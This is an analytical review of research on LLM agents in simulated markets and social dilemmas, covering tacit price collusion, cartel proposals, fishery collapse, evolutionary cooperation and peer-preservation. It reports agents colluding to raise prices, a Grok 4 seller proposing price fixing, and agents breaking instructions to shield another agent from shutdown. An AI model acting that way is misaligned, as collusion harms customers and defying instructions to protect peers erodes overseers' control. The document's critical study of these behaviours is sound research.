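Competitive profit in this market is 0.0815 per seller and monopoly profit is 0.2011. Sellers in the Claude markets earned an average of 0.176 over the last 50 rounds, so their index was

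$$\Delta = \frac{0.176-0.0815}{0.2011-0.0815} = \frac{0.0945}{0.1196} \approx 0.79.$$

The table gives the results for the markets in which all four sellers ran the same model. The last five columns show how many of the 20 runs ended in each way.

| Model | Average index (95% interval) | Average price | Near monopoly | Partly collusive | Near competition | Overpriced | Below cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
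| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.88) | 1.91 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 (0.54 to 0.87) | 2.29 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.45) | 1.51 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 (−0.45 to 0.17) | 2.62 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 2 |

GPT-5 nano's index is negative mainly because its sellers charged too much. If all four sellers charge 3.00, together they sell to only 7 percent of customers and earn about 0.034 each, for an index of roughly −0.4. The index would be almost the same if they all charged 1.14, but customers would be much better off. In the actual GPT-5 nano markets, prices never settled and customers were about as badly off as under a monopoly. Four of the 20 runs ended near monopoly profit, so it would be too strong to say that GPT sellers do not collude.

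DeepSeek's average also reflects a typical run poorly. Half of its runs ended near the competitive level after a series of one-cent price cuts, and a quarter ended near the monopoly level.

The Claude and Gemini sellers kept prices high rather passively. In every run, all Claude sellers opened at 2.50 and all Gemini sellers at 3.00. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped changing. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Claude sellers lowered their own price in the next round only 18 percent of the time, and Gemini sellers 22 percent. Economists usually explain tacit collusion by the threat of retaliation, which was uncommon here. In four Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half of the competitive profit, and described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. High prices in these markets may come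 more from inertia than from strategy, though they cost customers just as much.

Lee tested only one market and one prompt, with reasoning off or at its minimum. The prompt is a shortened form of the profit wording, which had produced the higher prices with GPT-4, so another wording might well give lower figures. The ranking covers only cheap models and is not a ranking of companies. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 reached 0.43 in the two-seller market, a result that GPT-5 nano's behaviour would have predicted poorly.

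### What happens when the sellers run different models

Sellers that can't communicate have to guess what their rivals will do, which should be easier for copies of the same model. Mixed markets might therefore be more competitive. To test this, Lee subtracted the average index of the relevant same-model markets from the index of each mixed market.

| Sellers | Index in the mixed market | Average of the same-model markets | Difference |
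|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | +0.16 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | +0.25 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | +0.06 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | −0.19 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | −0.36 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.38 |

The average index was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across same-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pairs that included Gemini scored higher than expected, and the other pairs scored lower. Lee attributes this to the opening prices. Gemini starts highest, so prices are still higher when they stop falling after about 30 rounds. Claude starts lower, and a partner such as DeepSeek, which responds to most early price cuts by cutting its own price, pulls the price down further before Claude stops reacting.

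The market with Gemini and Claude was the most collusive of all, partly because its average price, 2.08, was close to the profit-maximizing price of 2.05. Gemini sellers on their own priced too high, averaging 2.29. Profits were higher in the mixed market than in the Gemini-only market, and customers were slightly better off.

The evidence for most of these differences is weak. None of the seven remains statistically significant on Lee's main test after correction for the number of comparisons, though the fall in the market with all four models does on a second test. The results for the pair of Gemini and GPT show how unreliable an average over ten runs can be. Lee ran half of each market's runs on September 16, 2026 and the other half the next day, with identical settings. This pair's average index was 0.05 on the first day and 0.65 on the second, so mixing seemed to reduce collusion on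 the first day and increase it on the second.

Two other results are firmer. First, a single unstable model, GPT, was usually enough to keep the whole market from settling. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers reached stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them. Second, the model that kept prices high did not gain the most from them. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the Gemini sellers charged an average of 1.85 and captured 0.59 of the possible gain, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and captured 0.87. Across the six pairs, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT, though Claude came slightly ahead of DeepSeek in the market with all four models.

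Giving copies of one model different instructions can create a "mixed" market, just as using different models can. Fish and colleagues paired a GPT-4 seller that had the profit wording with one that had the undercutting wording, and both charged more than the competitive price. The seller with the profit wording charged more and earned less than the other, but it charged less than it had against a copy of itself.

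*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested mixed pairs in a different kind of market. Two firms with different costs each decide how much of two products to make, and their total output sets the prices. Collusion here means dividing the market so that each firm takes over one product. The design follows an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 firms divided the market this way without communicating. The new experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs, then in the three possible mixed pairs, with 15 runs each.

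Each run received a grade from 0 to 4 for how much more the firms specialized than they would under ordinary competition. The average was 3.1, and half of all runs received a 4. According to Lee, who reviewed these results, mixed pairs had broadly similar grades to same-model pairs. So the finding that mixing models from different companies does not reliably prevent collusion holds in two different markets and with largely different models. However, the grade measures which firm makes what, not prices or profits, so it can't be used to judge whether collusion cost customers as much in one experiment as in the other.

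### Why another team found collusion fragile

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that differences between sellers easily break up collusion. But its main experiments used an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and varied other things about the sellers. The paper did not test models from different companies against each other.

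| Study | What differed between the sellers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lee | Company and model | Higher or lower profits depending on the models, with no clear average effect |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Company and model | Similar degree of market division |
| Fish and colleagues | Wording of the instructions | Both sellers above the competitive price |
| Keppo and colleagues | Patience, access to rivals' prices, type of algorithm | Lower prices |
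| Keppo and colleagues | Model size (32 or 14 billion parameters) | Almost no change in price, but slower agreement |

The researchers varied patience by telling a seller either to value profit in the next round at 95 percent of profit now or to ignore the future. They varied information by hiding the rival's past prices from one seller. They ran each combination ten times. Each run ended when prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. They then repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, using five runs each.

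Keppo and colleagues report prices but not the collusion index. One can approximate the index from the demand formula by assuming that both sellers charge the average price.

| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: price (index) | GPT-5-mini: price (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 (0.91) | 2.31 (0.14) |
| Two impatient | 1.47 (0.00) | 1.05 (−1.75) |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 (0.49) | 2.00 (0.96) |
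| One with rival prices, one without | 1.58 (0.36) | 2.09 (0.83) |

In the DeepSeek column, pairing a patient seller with an impatient one roughly halves the gain from collusion compared with two patient sellers, the most collusive pair available. The mixed pair's price, 1.62, is almost the same as the average of the two same-type pairs, 1.64, so by Lee's method mixing has almost no effect. Prices fell because one seller had been told not to care about the future, and they fell further when both had.

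The disagreement between the two studies comes largely from this choice of baseline. Some of Lee's mixtures also look fragile when measured against the more collusive model alone. Replacing two of four Claude sellers with DeepSeek sellers, for example, cut the index from 0.79 to 0.33. Lee's comparison isn't possible for the other differences that Keppo and colleagues tested. They never ran a market in which both sellers lacked the rival's prices, so the lower price could come from the inequality between the sellers or from one having less information. They also never paired two 14-billion-parameter models.

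The GPT-5-mini results give even less support to the idea that differences break collusion. Keppo and colleagues describe them as consistent with the DeepSeek results, which is correct for prices, since the unequal pairs again charged less than two patient sellers and customers benefited. But two patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged 2.31, far more than the 1.92 that maximizes their joint profit. The unequal pairs charged about 2.00 and 2.09, which would have earned them much more profit. The effect of unequal patience on profit therefore reversed between the two models. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when Claude joined Gemini in Lee's market.

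When a language model competed against an older type of algorithm, which learns by trial and error from the profits it earns, none of the pairs settled on stable prices within 1,000 rounds. When the older algorithm kept learning during the game, the lower of the two final prices still averaged 1.58, which was above the competitive price of 1.47 and the same as in the pair with unequal information.

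Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of identical sellers. Three reached an average price of 2.00, four reached 1.63, and five never settled. The competitive price is 1.47 for two sellers, but Lee calculated that it is 1.33 for four with the same demand formula. Four sellers therefore raised prices about 23 percent above the competitive level, about the same proportion as the 22 percent for two. The paper gives only 11 percent for four because it measures all the increases from 1.47. Four sellers did take much longer to agree than two, averaging 542 rounds compared with 195.

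What the sellers can see also affects prices, but the effect varies between studies. In the DeepSeek experiment, prices were lower when one seller could not see its rival's prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), prices ranged from nearly monopoly level to fully competitive, depending on how the researchers set up the agents. The competitive prices came from agents that could see their rivals' prices but received past prices only as a summary. Agents may need detailed histories to recognise an invitation to raise prices, but this is a guess, because the set-ups changed more than one thing at a time.

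Findings also conflict on whether telling agents not to collude works. When Keppo and colleagues added such an instruction for GPT-5-mini, the price charged by two patient sellers fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave their firms a written ban on collusion and market division and saw no reliable improvement across their six pairs, some of which included GPT-5-mini. Only a system that monitored and fined the firms made a clear difference, lowering the average grade from 3.1 to 1.8. The different markets may explain the conflict, since a seller in a pricing game can obey the ban by charging less, but it is less obvious how a firm should obey when its own costs already make it profitable to concentrate on one product. However, neither team tried its ban in the other's market, so the cause could equally be the wording or the other models.

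### Auctions

Auctions allow collusion by buyers as well as by sellers. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same amount, $v$, to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push bids up to $v$, leaving no profit. If both agents bid close to zero, each would earn nearly $v/2$ on average.

The team again wrote two versions of the instructions and ran each 12 times. In one, they pointed out that lower bids mean higher profits for the winner, and the agents often bid well below $v$ and earned an average of $0.115v$, or 23 percent of the maximum. In the other, they pointed out that higher bids are more likely to win, and the agents bid almost the full value and earned $0.006v$, or about 1 percent. The wording therefore determined whether the agents colluded to any meaningful extent in the auction, whereas in the pricing game it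 changed how far GPT-4 sellers exceeded the competitive level.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated metals market in which five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, and the researchers treated the midpoint of 90 as the competitive price. Sellers could message one another once per round. The researchers compared markets where the sellers were all GPT-4.1, all Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or a mix of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

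| Sellers | Average trade price (95% interval) | Total profit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.44 (89.57 to 93.22) | 603 (474 to 746) |
| Mixed | 89.37 (87.82 to 90.97) | 638 (452 to 812) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.63 (86.33 to 90.97) | 536 (463 to 613) |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 sellers coordinate more and that Claude sellers compromise more readily with buyers. The sellers' asking prices and their written reasoning, as scored by another language model, support this. The prices and profits they obtained do not distinguish the groups, because all the intervals overlap. The mixed group's trade price lies between the other two, and its slightly higher profit could easily be due to chance.

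Communication also had mixed effects. With messaging, sellers showed more intention to coordinate and asked for higher prices. Trades went through at a somewhat higher price (90.52 compared with 87.71), but total profit was lower (451 compared with 613). The intervals again overlap in both comparisons. Higher asking prices raise profit only if buyers accept them, and these buyers could refuse.

A change in the instructions had a much clearer effect than a change of model. When GPT-4.1 sellers received a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them unless they kept healthy margins, the average trade price rose to 96.26, with an interval of 95.84 to 96.60. That is almost 6 more than without the message, while the gap between GPT-4.1 and Claude sellers was less than 3. The sellers' total profit was nevertheless lower, at 378 compared with 451 without the message, though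 the intervals for the two profits overlap.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers far more models. In each game, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could message one another. Their instructions were to maximize profit and did not mention coordination. OpenAI's o3 read the logs and scored each agent's conduct from 0 to 10 for illegality. All 13 models produced games with scores of 7 or more. The share of such games ranged from 75 percent for Grok 4 to 19 percent for Grok 3, both from xAI.

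Other companies' models also differed widely. DeepSeek R1 reached 71 percent and DeepSeek V3 26 percent, while OpenAI's o4-mini, o3 and GPT-4o reached 62, 51 and 23 percent. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were close, at 36 and 32 percent. Among the OpenAI and DeepSeek models, the reasoning models scored higher than the conventional ones, but Grok 3 Mini, at high reasoning effort, reached only 30 percent.

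The quoted messages are strong evidence that models from many companies will propose price fixing when they have a profit goal and a chat channel. One Grok 4 seller told the others what price to ask and suggested taking turns at the highest bid. The percentages are less reliable, because the post does not give the number of games each model played and o3 was both the judge and one of the models being judged. Some of what o3 marked as collusion was a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price, which is ordinary bargaining in many markets. The prompt also told agents that a separate system handled risk checks, which may have led them to leave legal concerns to that system.

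The same game numbers appear under several models, so the groups were probably mixed. If so, a model's score depends partly on its partners. An agent that would never start a cartel may still join one that Grok 4 proposes, and an agent that tries to start one may fail because its partners ignore its messages. Researchers would need to test same-model groups to tell how much of the range from 19 to 75 percent is due to the models themselves.

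## Repeating an experiment later and on newer versions

The pricing and cooperation studies mostly compared models that were on sale at the same time. Researchers have also repeated three earlier multi-agent experiments: the shared fishery, an evolutionary version of the prisoner's dilemma, and a set of tests of whether agents protect one another from shutdown. None of the repeats changed only the model version, which limits what we can learn from them about newer models.

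### The fishery in 2024 and 2025

Piatti and colleagues ran the fishery and its pasture and pollution variants five times each with every model, and counted a run as a success if the resource lasted all twelve months. Their main results cover 13 models with 15 runs each. Eight never succeeded. GPT-4o succeeded in 8 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1, so the resource collapsed in 170 of 195 runs.

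Many of the failing agents probably got the arithmetic wrong rather than choosing to be greedy. When the team asked each model separately to pick a sustainable catch, none did so more than 30 percent of the time. The models that did better on this test also kept the resource going for longer. The team then added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, and average survival rose by four months. The sentence could have helped by prompting agents to consider what would happen if everybody did the same, or by giving them the number they had failed to work out.

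*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* repeated the fishery scenario in 2025 with three runs per model, but not the pasture and pollution scenarios. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o kept fish in the lake in all three runs, while GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and four Llama models emptied it within two months. These outcomes agree with the original ones, but they were also the easiest to reproduce, because the repeat did not include Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-110B or GPT-4, which had sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed in 2024. Three runs are also very few, since a model that succeeds half the time has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all three.

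The warning sentence worked again, and on more models. Nine models emptied the lake without it. With it, seven of them lasted longer, and the two Llama 2 models did not improve. Survival rose from 1 month to 12 for GPT-3.5, from 2 to 12 for Llama 3 8B, and from 1 to 12 for GPT-4o mini, which was not in the original experiment. The sentence didn't shorten survival for any model, so the direction of its effect is the best-supported finding from the fishery.

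Among the other new models, DeepSeek-V3 sustained the lake in every run and two small Qwen2.5 models did not. Translating the instructions from English into Japanese barely changed how long the lake lasted. It still lasted 12 months with DeepSeek-V3 and 1 month with GPT-4o mini, and went from 12 months to 11 with GPT-4o. The study concludes that language made no significant difference, but the catches differed. DeepSeek-V3 agents caught 119 tons each under the English instructions and 86 under the Japanese ones, while GPT-4o agents caught 71 and 87. Translation therefore seems to have affected how well the agents used the lake.

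The team also reversed the scenario, so that housemates had to remove trash before it made their house unlivable. Eight of eleven models managed this in every run, although only three of them had sustained the lake. The team suggests that the agents were averse to losses, as people often are. A simpler possible explanation is that some models tend to name large quantities, which would empty a lake but keep a house clean, whether or not the model understood either problem.

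The most surprising result was that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo, which perform similarly when each plays with copies of itself, performed very differently in groups with one GPT-4o mini agent. Four DeepSeek agents with one GPT-4o mini agent also kept the fish stock from collapsing for the full year in every run. Four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o mini agent never did, and lasted 3.7 months on average. In both groups, the GPT-4o mini agent overfished in the first month, before the agents could talk, and then cut its catch after the others objected.

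By then, a return to the usual 10 tons each is not enough. If four agents catch 10 tons and the fifth catches 20, 40 tons remain and the stock recovers only to 80. If each agent then catches 10 tons a month, the stock falls to 60, then to 20, and runs out in the fourth month. Just to stop the decline, the agents have to limit themselves to 8 tons each. The DeepSeek groups evidently cut back far enough, and the GPT-4-turbo groups may not have. The study emphasizes that strong models can persuade weaker ones to show restraint. The strong models did persuade them, but this kept the stock from running out with only one of the two strong models. With three DeepSeek agents and two GPT-4o mini agents, one run in three lasted the year.

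### Newer models under new rules

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) put eight newer models into a changed version of the fishery. The fish still double each round, but every agent now needs 7 tons per round to survive. An agent that falls short and can't cover the gap from its savings leaves the game for good. In the self-governed version, agents can also write laws, such as catch limits or transfers between agents, as short computer programs and vote on them. Rehm ran both versions in a lake with a constant capacity of 100 tons and in two lakes whose capacity shrinks, one to 65 tons and the other to 56.

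The table shows results for the lake that did not shrink. Each figure is the number of runs out of five that lasted all twelve rounds with the stated outcome.

| Model | No laws: nobody starved | No laws: at least one agent left | With laws: nobody starved | With laws: at least one agent left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
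| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

With laws, five of the eight models kept the whole group alive in every run. Without laws, which is closer to the 2024 game, only GPT-5.4 Mini did. Neither result shows that newer models cooperate better than the models tested in 2024, which succeeded in 25 of 195 runs, because the rules differ too much.

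For example, Mistral Large 3's agents never overfished when they had no laws, and the lake lasted in every run. Piatti and colleagues would have counted this as a perfect record. But the agents caught too little and most of them starved, so the model failed every run by Rehm's measure.

The new rules may also have made the game easier, because they include a figure, 7 tons, that happens to be a safe catch when the sustainable limit is 10. GPT-5.4 Mini, the only model with a perfect record in both versions, may have adopted that figure. Its agents caught equal amounts and took 70 percent of the sustainable total in every run, which is exactly 7 tons each per round.

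Claude Haiku 4.5 comes closest to repeating the 2024 result, in which Claude 3 Haiku emptied the resource in the first month of every run. Without laws, Haiku 4.5's agents overfished in every round, and the lake collapsed after 2.6 rounds on average. All five agents were still in the game at that point, so starvation did not contribute. Haiku 4.5 is a much newer model from the same product line, and its lake collapsed under rules that should have made collapse easier to avoid.

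Five runs per model are too few for finer comparisons. A model that succeeds 55 percent of the time will succeed in all five runs about one time in twenty. Even the benefit of self-government is uncertain. Across all eight models, nobody starved in 21 of 40 runs without laws and 30 of 40 with them, but the difference is not statistically significant after correction for Rehm's six comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed four of the nine additional successes, and Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws than without. In the lake that shrank to 65 tons, only 2 of 40 runs succeeded with laws, the same number as without.

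Rehm's experiments on voting give more consistent results. Rehm took a law from one of the games, changed when it would remove an agent from the group, and asked all eight models to vote on it. When the removal was immediate and the ballot named the agent, 8 percent of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen in a later round and the ballot showed no immediate effect, 55 percent were. Seven of the eight models approved the delayed removal more often, even though the models differ greatly in how well they run a fishery. In a follow-up, an immediate removal that did not name the agent got 15 percent, so the delay seems to have mattered more than the anonymity.

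### The evolutionary prisoner's dilemma

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing one move at a time. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. The "default" prompt described the game openly, the "prose" prompt disguised it as a situation such as a trade negotiation, and the "refine" prompt had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. GPT-4o then turned all the strategies into code.

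The researchers simulated a population of 12 players, each with one of these attitudes. For every match of 1,000 rounds, each player drew a random strategy of its type. After all the players had played each other, the simulation replaced a random player with a copy of one player, with high scorers more likely to be copied. This continued until one attitude had taken over the whole population. If attitude made no difference to scores, each would take over with a probability equal to its starting share. Aggressive players should then take over 33 percent of the time when they start as 4 of the 12, and 67 percent when they start as 8.

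*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 simulated populations per condition instead of 100. Cooperative players won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. When populations started with an even mix of players, aggressive players took over in only 4 to 19 percent of runs, depending on the model and prompt.

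That count depends on some very small differences. Neutral players won most often in the other two combinations, in one of them by 4 runs out of 500. Neutral strategies also usually play much like cooperative ones. An earlier version of the paper had counted nine combinations, partly because one set of Gemini 3.1 Pro strategies contained 7 strategies instead of 75. The share of aggressive outcomes is a better guide. It ranged from 2 to 27 percent and was below the starting share of 33 percent in all 12 combinations, as it had been in all six combinations in 2025. Aggressive strategies were therefore at a disadvantage across six models and three prompts.

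Two other effects also kept their direction. When the researchers gave each move a 10 percent chance of being reversed, aggressive players won more often from an even start in all 18 combinations across the two studies. An accidental defection looks like a betrayal, which makes cooperation harder to maintain. The refine prompt raised the payoff of aggressive strategies relative to cooperative ones in all six models, but by very different amounts. The ratio of the two payoffs rose from 0.82 to 0.87 for GPT-4o and from 0.61 to 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

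The highest share of aggressive outcomes in the repeat was 77 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the prose prompt and moves subject to random reversal. Aggressive players made up 67 percent of that population at the start, so the strategies added about ten points to what chance alone would give. Without the reversals, the same strategies led to aggressive outcomes 65 percent of the time, slightly less than the aggressive players' starting share. With reversals, two other combinations of model and prompt also exceeded 67 percent, both using Google models. The paper's text counts only two combinations above 67 percent in total, but its results put Gemini 3.1 Pro with the prose prompt at 70 percent.

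### Does the company matter more than the generation?

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model predicts the outcome better than the model's generation does. Results from populations that start with 8 aggressive players, without random reversals, are a good test of this because they vary so much. The table shows the percentage of runs in which aggressive players took over.

| Model | Default | Prose | Refine | Average |
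|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66 | 35 | 49 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22 | 46 | 28 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36 | 41 | 50 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 32 | 59 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 65 | 56 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 60 | 62 | 53 |

Under the default prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's figure is 44 points lower than GPT-4o's, while the four newer models differ from one another by at most 24 points. Averaged across the prompts, the figure changes by 18 points between OpenAI's generations and by 8 between Anthropic's. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models differ by only 2 points, and Google's two models are 14 to 21 points above them. Differences between companies are therefore about as large as differences between generations. The prompt can make a larger difference than either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6's figure ranges from 12 to 59 percent across prompts.

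The paper's significance tests do not support the company explanation either. From an even start with the default prompt, aggressive players won 14 percent of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 2 percent with each of the other three newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro differed significantly from all three, including Google's other model, and those three did not differ significantly from one another.

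One or two models per company would be too few even if the results were clearer. The models also come from different tiers. Zúñiga Bolívar treats GPT-5.4 Mini, a small model, as the successor to the full-sized GPT-4o, so only the Claude comparison stays within a product line. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the newer models, whereas OpenAI's model had come last in the donor game. Either the change in generation or the change in tier could explain the difference.

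The procedure also changed. In 2025, GPT-4o wrote the code for every strategy, while in the repeat each company's own model did. A model that writes good strategies but faulty code would get different results under the two procedures.

Claude's default results from an even start are nearly identical in both studies, with 4 percent aggressive outcomes for version 3.5 and 2 percent for version 4.6. Random reversals reduced cooperative outcomes by an average of 6 points in the newer version and 13 in the older one, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Zúñiga Bolívar decided against rerunning Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check, arguing that adding one experiment to settle one hypothesis would mean choosing the analysis based on the results. That concern is reasonable, but a plan to rerun both older models in every condition would have avoided the problem and allowed a much better comparison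 of generations.

### Larger groups

Zúñiga Bolívar also describes an apparent conflict with *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), citing it as finding that newer models lead to worse outcomes for the group. The version of that paper presented at a workshop in May 2026 tested only current models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini), so it provides no evidence about whether newer models lead to worse outcomes than older ones. It does show that group size can change the result for the same models.

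The models again wrote strategies in advance, this time under instructions to be either selfish or collective-minded. Simulated users then copied the model and attitude of more successful users over 2,000 generations. The researchers used three games: a public goods game, a shared-resource game, and one in which the group avoids a disaster if at least half of its members contribute. They measured welfare on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0 percent) to the best (100 percent).

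| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Disaster avoidance | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies dominated all three games in the larger groups, partly because of the payoffs. For each unit an agent contributes to the public good, it gets back 0.5 units in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Players also see only how many others cooperated in the last round, so they cannot single out a defector.

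Group size may explain why GPT-5.4 Mini's tendency to defect failed in one study and succeeded in the other. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, its aggressive strategies defected almost all the time and earned very little, because a single opponent can easily retaliate. In groups of 64, players cannot retaliate against one player, and GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies made up 65 percent of the final population in the public goods game and 80 percent in the disaster game. But the instructions and the selection method also differed between the studies, so this explanation is untested.

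No model did best in every game, either. Gemini's strategies maintained good welfare in the public goods game even when all of them were selfish, but in the shared-resource game with groups of 64, they reached only half of the possible welfare even when all were collective-minded.

### Protecting other agents from shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a routine task that would contribute to another agent's shutdown if it followed its instructions. Across eight models and six scenarios, agents sometimes broke their instructions in ways that protected the other agent. They did so more often when records showed that the two had worked well together. Some models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, also openly refused the task on ethical grounds.

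Another team repeated the experiment on five of the eight models: Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The team tested only the kinds of misbehaviour for which the original results were statistically significant, and ran each combination of model, scenario and relationship 50 times. In most scenarios, a better relationship again led to more protection. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The repeat supports the claim that better relationships increase protection, but the rates themselves are less dependable.

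To test whether peer-preservation is specific to AI agents, the second team replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation, and kept the history of the relationship the same. In the four models tested, the rates of peer-preservation did not differ significantly between people and AI agents. The behaviour may therefore be a more general reluctance to harm a colleague, or a bias towards those who have been helpful in the past, rather than the loyalty among AI systems that its name suggests.

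Rehm found little sign of such reluctance in the fishery. Telling voters that an agent would not survive its removal lowered approval by only 10 points on average, and the drop was larger than that in only three of the eight models. Requiring evidence and a prior warning lowered approval by 28 points. But agents in a shrinking fishery could gain from a colleague's removal, whereas the agents in Potter and colleagues' tests had nothing at stake. Agents could therefore have a real tendency to protect others and still approve a removal when they stand to gain from it.

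The effect of reasoning depends on the model. As reasoning effort rose, Gemini 3 Flash protected the other agent more often, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 did so less often. A newer version, Kimi K3, showed no consistent pattern. If only one model had been tested, the conclusion about whether reasoning makes agents safer in this respect would have depended on which one it was. Because reasoning effort can change the result, a repeat that uses a company's default setting could also come out differently if the company has changed that default.

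The second team also tested five sizes of Qwen 3.5, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters. Larger models generally misbehaved less, though not with every increase in size, and a better relationship increased protection only in some cases. The smallest model looked up its history with the other agent in only about 46 percent of runs, so in the rest it could not have reacted to the relationship. Adding one sentence to the task raised this to 99 percent. If the team had not checked whether the model read the record, they might have concluded that it read the record and was indifferent to it.

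A final test measured misbehaviour in one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its training. The total rate stayed between 15 and 18 percent, but the mix changed. One kind of misbehaviour fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percent, while another rose from 0.7 to 5.0 percent. A team that measured only the first kind would have reported a large improvement.

### When a hosted model changes without notice

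The large discrepancy for Gemini 3 Flash may have arisen because Google changed the model or the system around it while keeping the name, a problem that would affect many other experiments. When Potter and colleagues reran the model after publishing their paper, using the same software and settings, their own results changed too. Researchers can use Gemini 3 Flash only through Google's servers and can't inspect it, so nobody outside Google can confirm this explanation.

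Chance is another possible explanation. If an agent misbehaves in half of all runs and never changes, two sets of 50 runs will still differ by more than 10 percentage points about a third of the time, and by more than 20 points about one time in twenty. Because each model was tested in several scenarios and relationships, one or two gaps of that size would not be surprising. The second team also reached the models through a different intermediary service, which could have affected the results for all five.

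The same uncertainty applies to experiments run in stages. Zúñiga Bolívar replaced the incomplete sets of Gemini 3.1 Pro strategies with new ones generated later than the default set. The model had the same name, but it was a "preview" release. If Google had updated it in the meantime, the comparison between prompts would also be a comparison between versions.

Recording the exact model snapshot helps where a company offers one. Open models allow a stronger check, because researchers can keep the files and run them on their own machines. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* ran the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models this way on a Dutch supercomputer. DeepSeek-V3 is also open, but it was too large to run this way, so the study used DeepSeek's own service and could not control the version as it could with the other models.

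## Changing the wording, format or payoffs while keeping the model

Agents running on the same model version can behave differently when their prompts change. GPT-4 sellers charged less when their instructions mentioned undercutting, and several models stopped cooperating when researchers told them to maximize their own points. Those instructions gave the agents something new to consider, but some prompt changes that should make no difference have had equally large effects.

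### One persona in three formats

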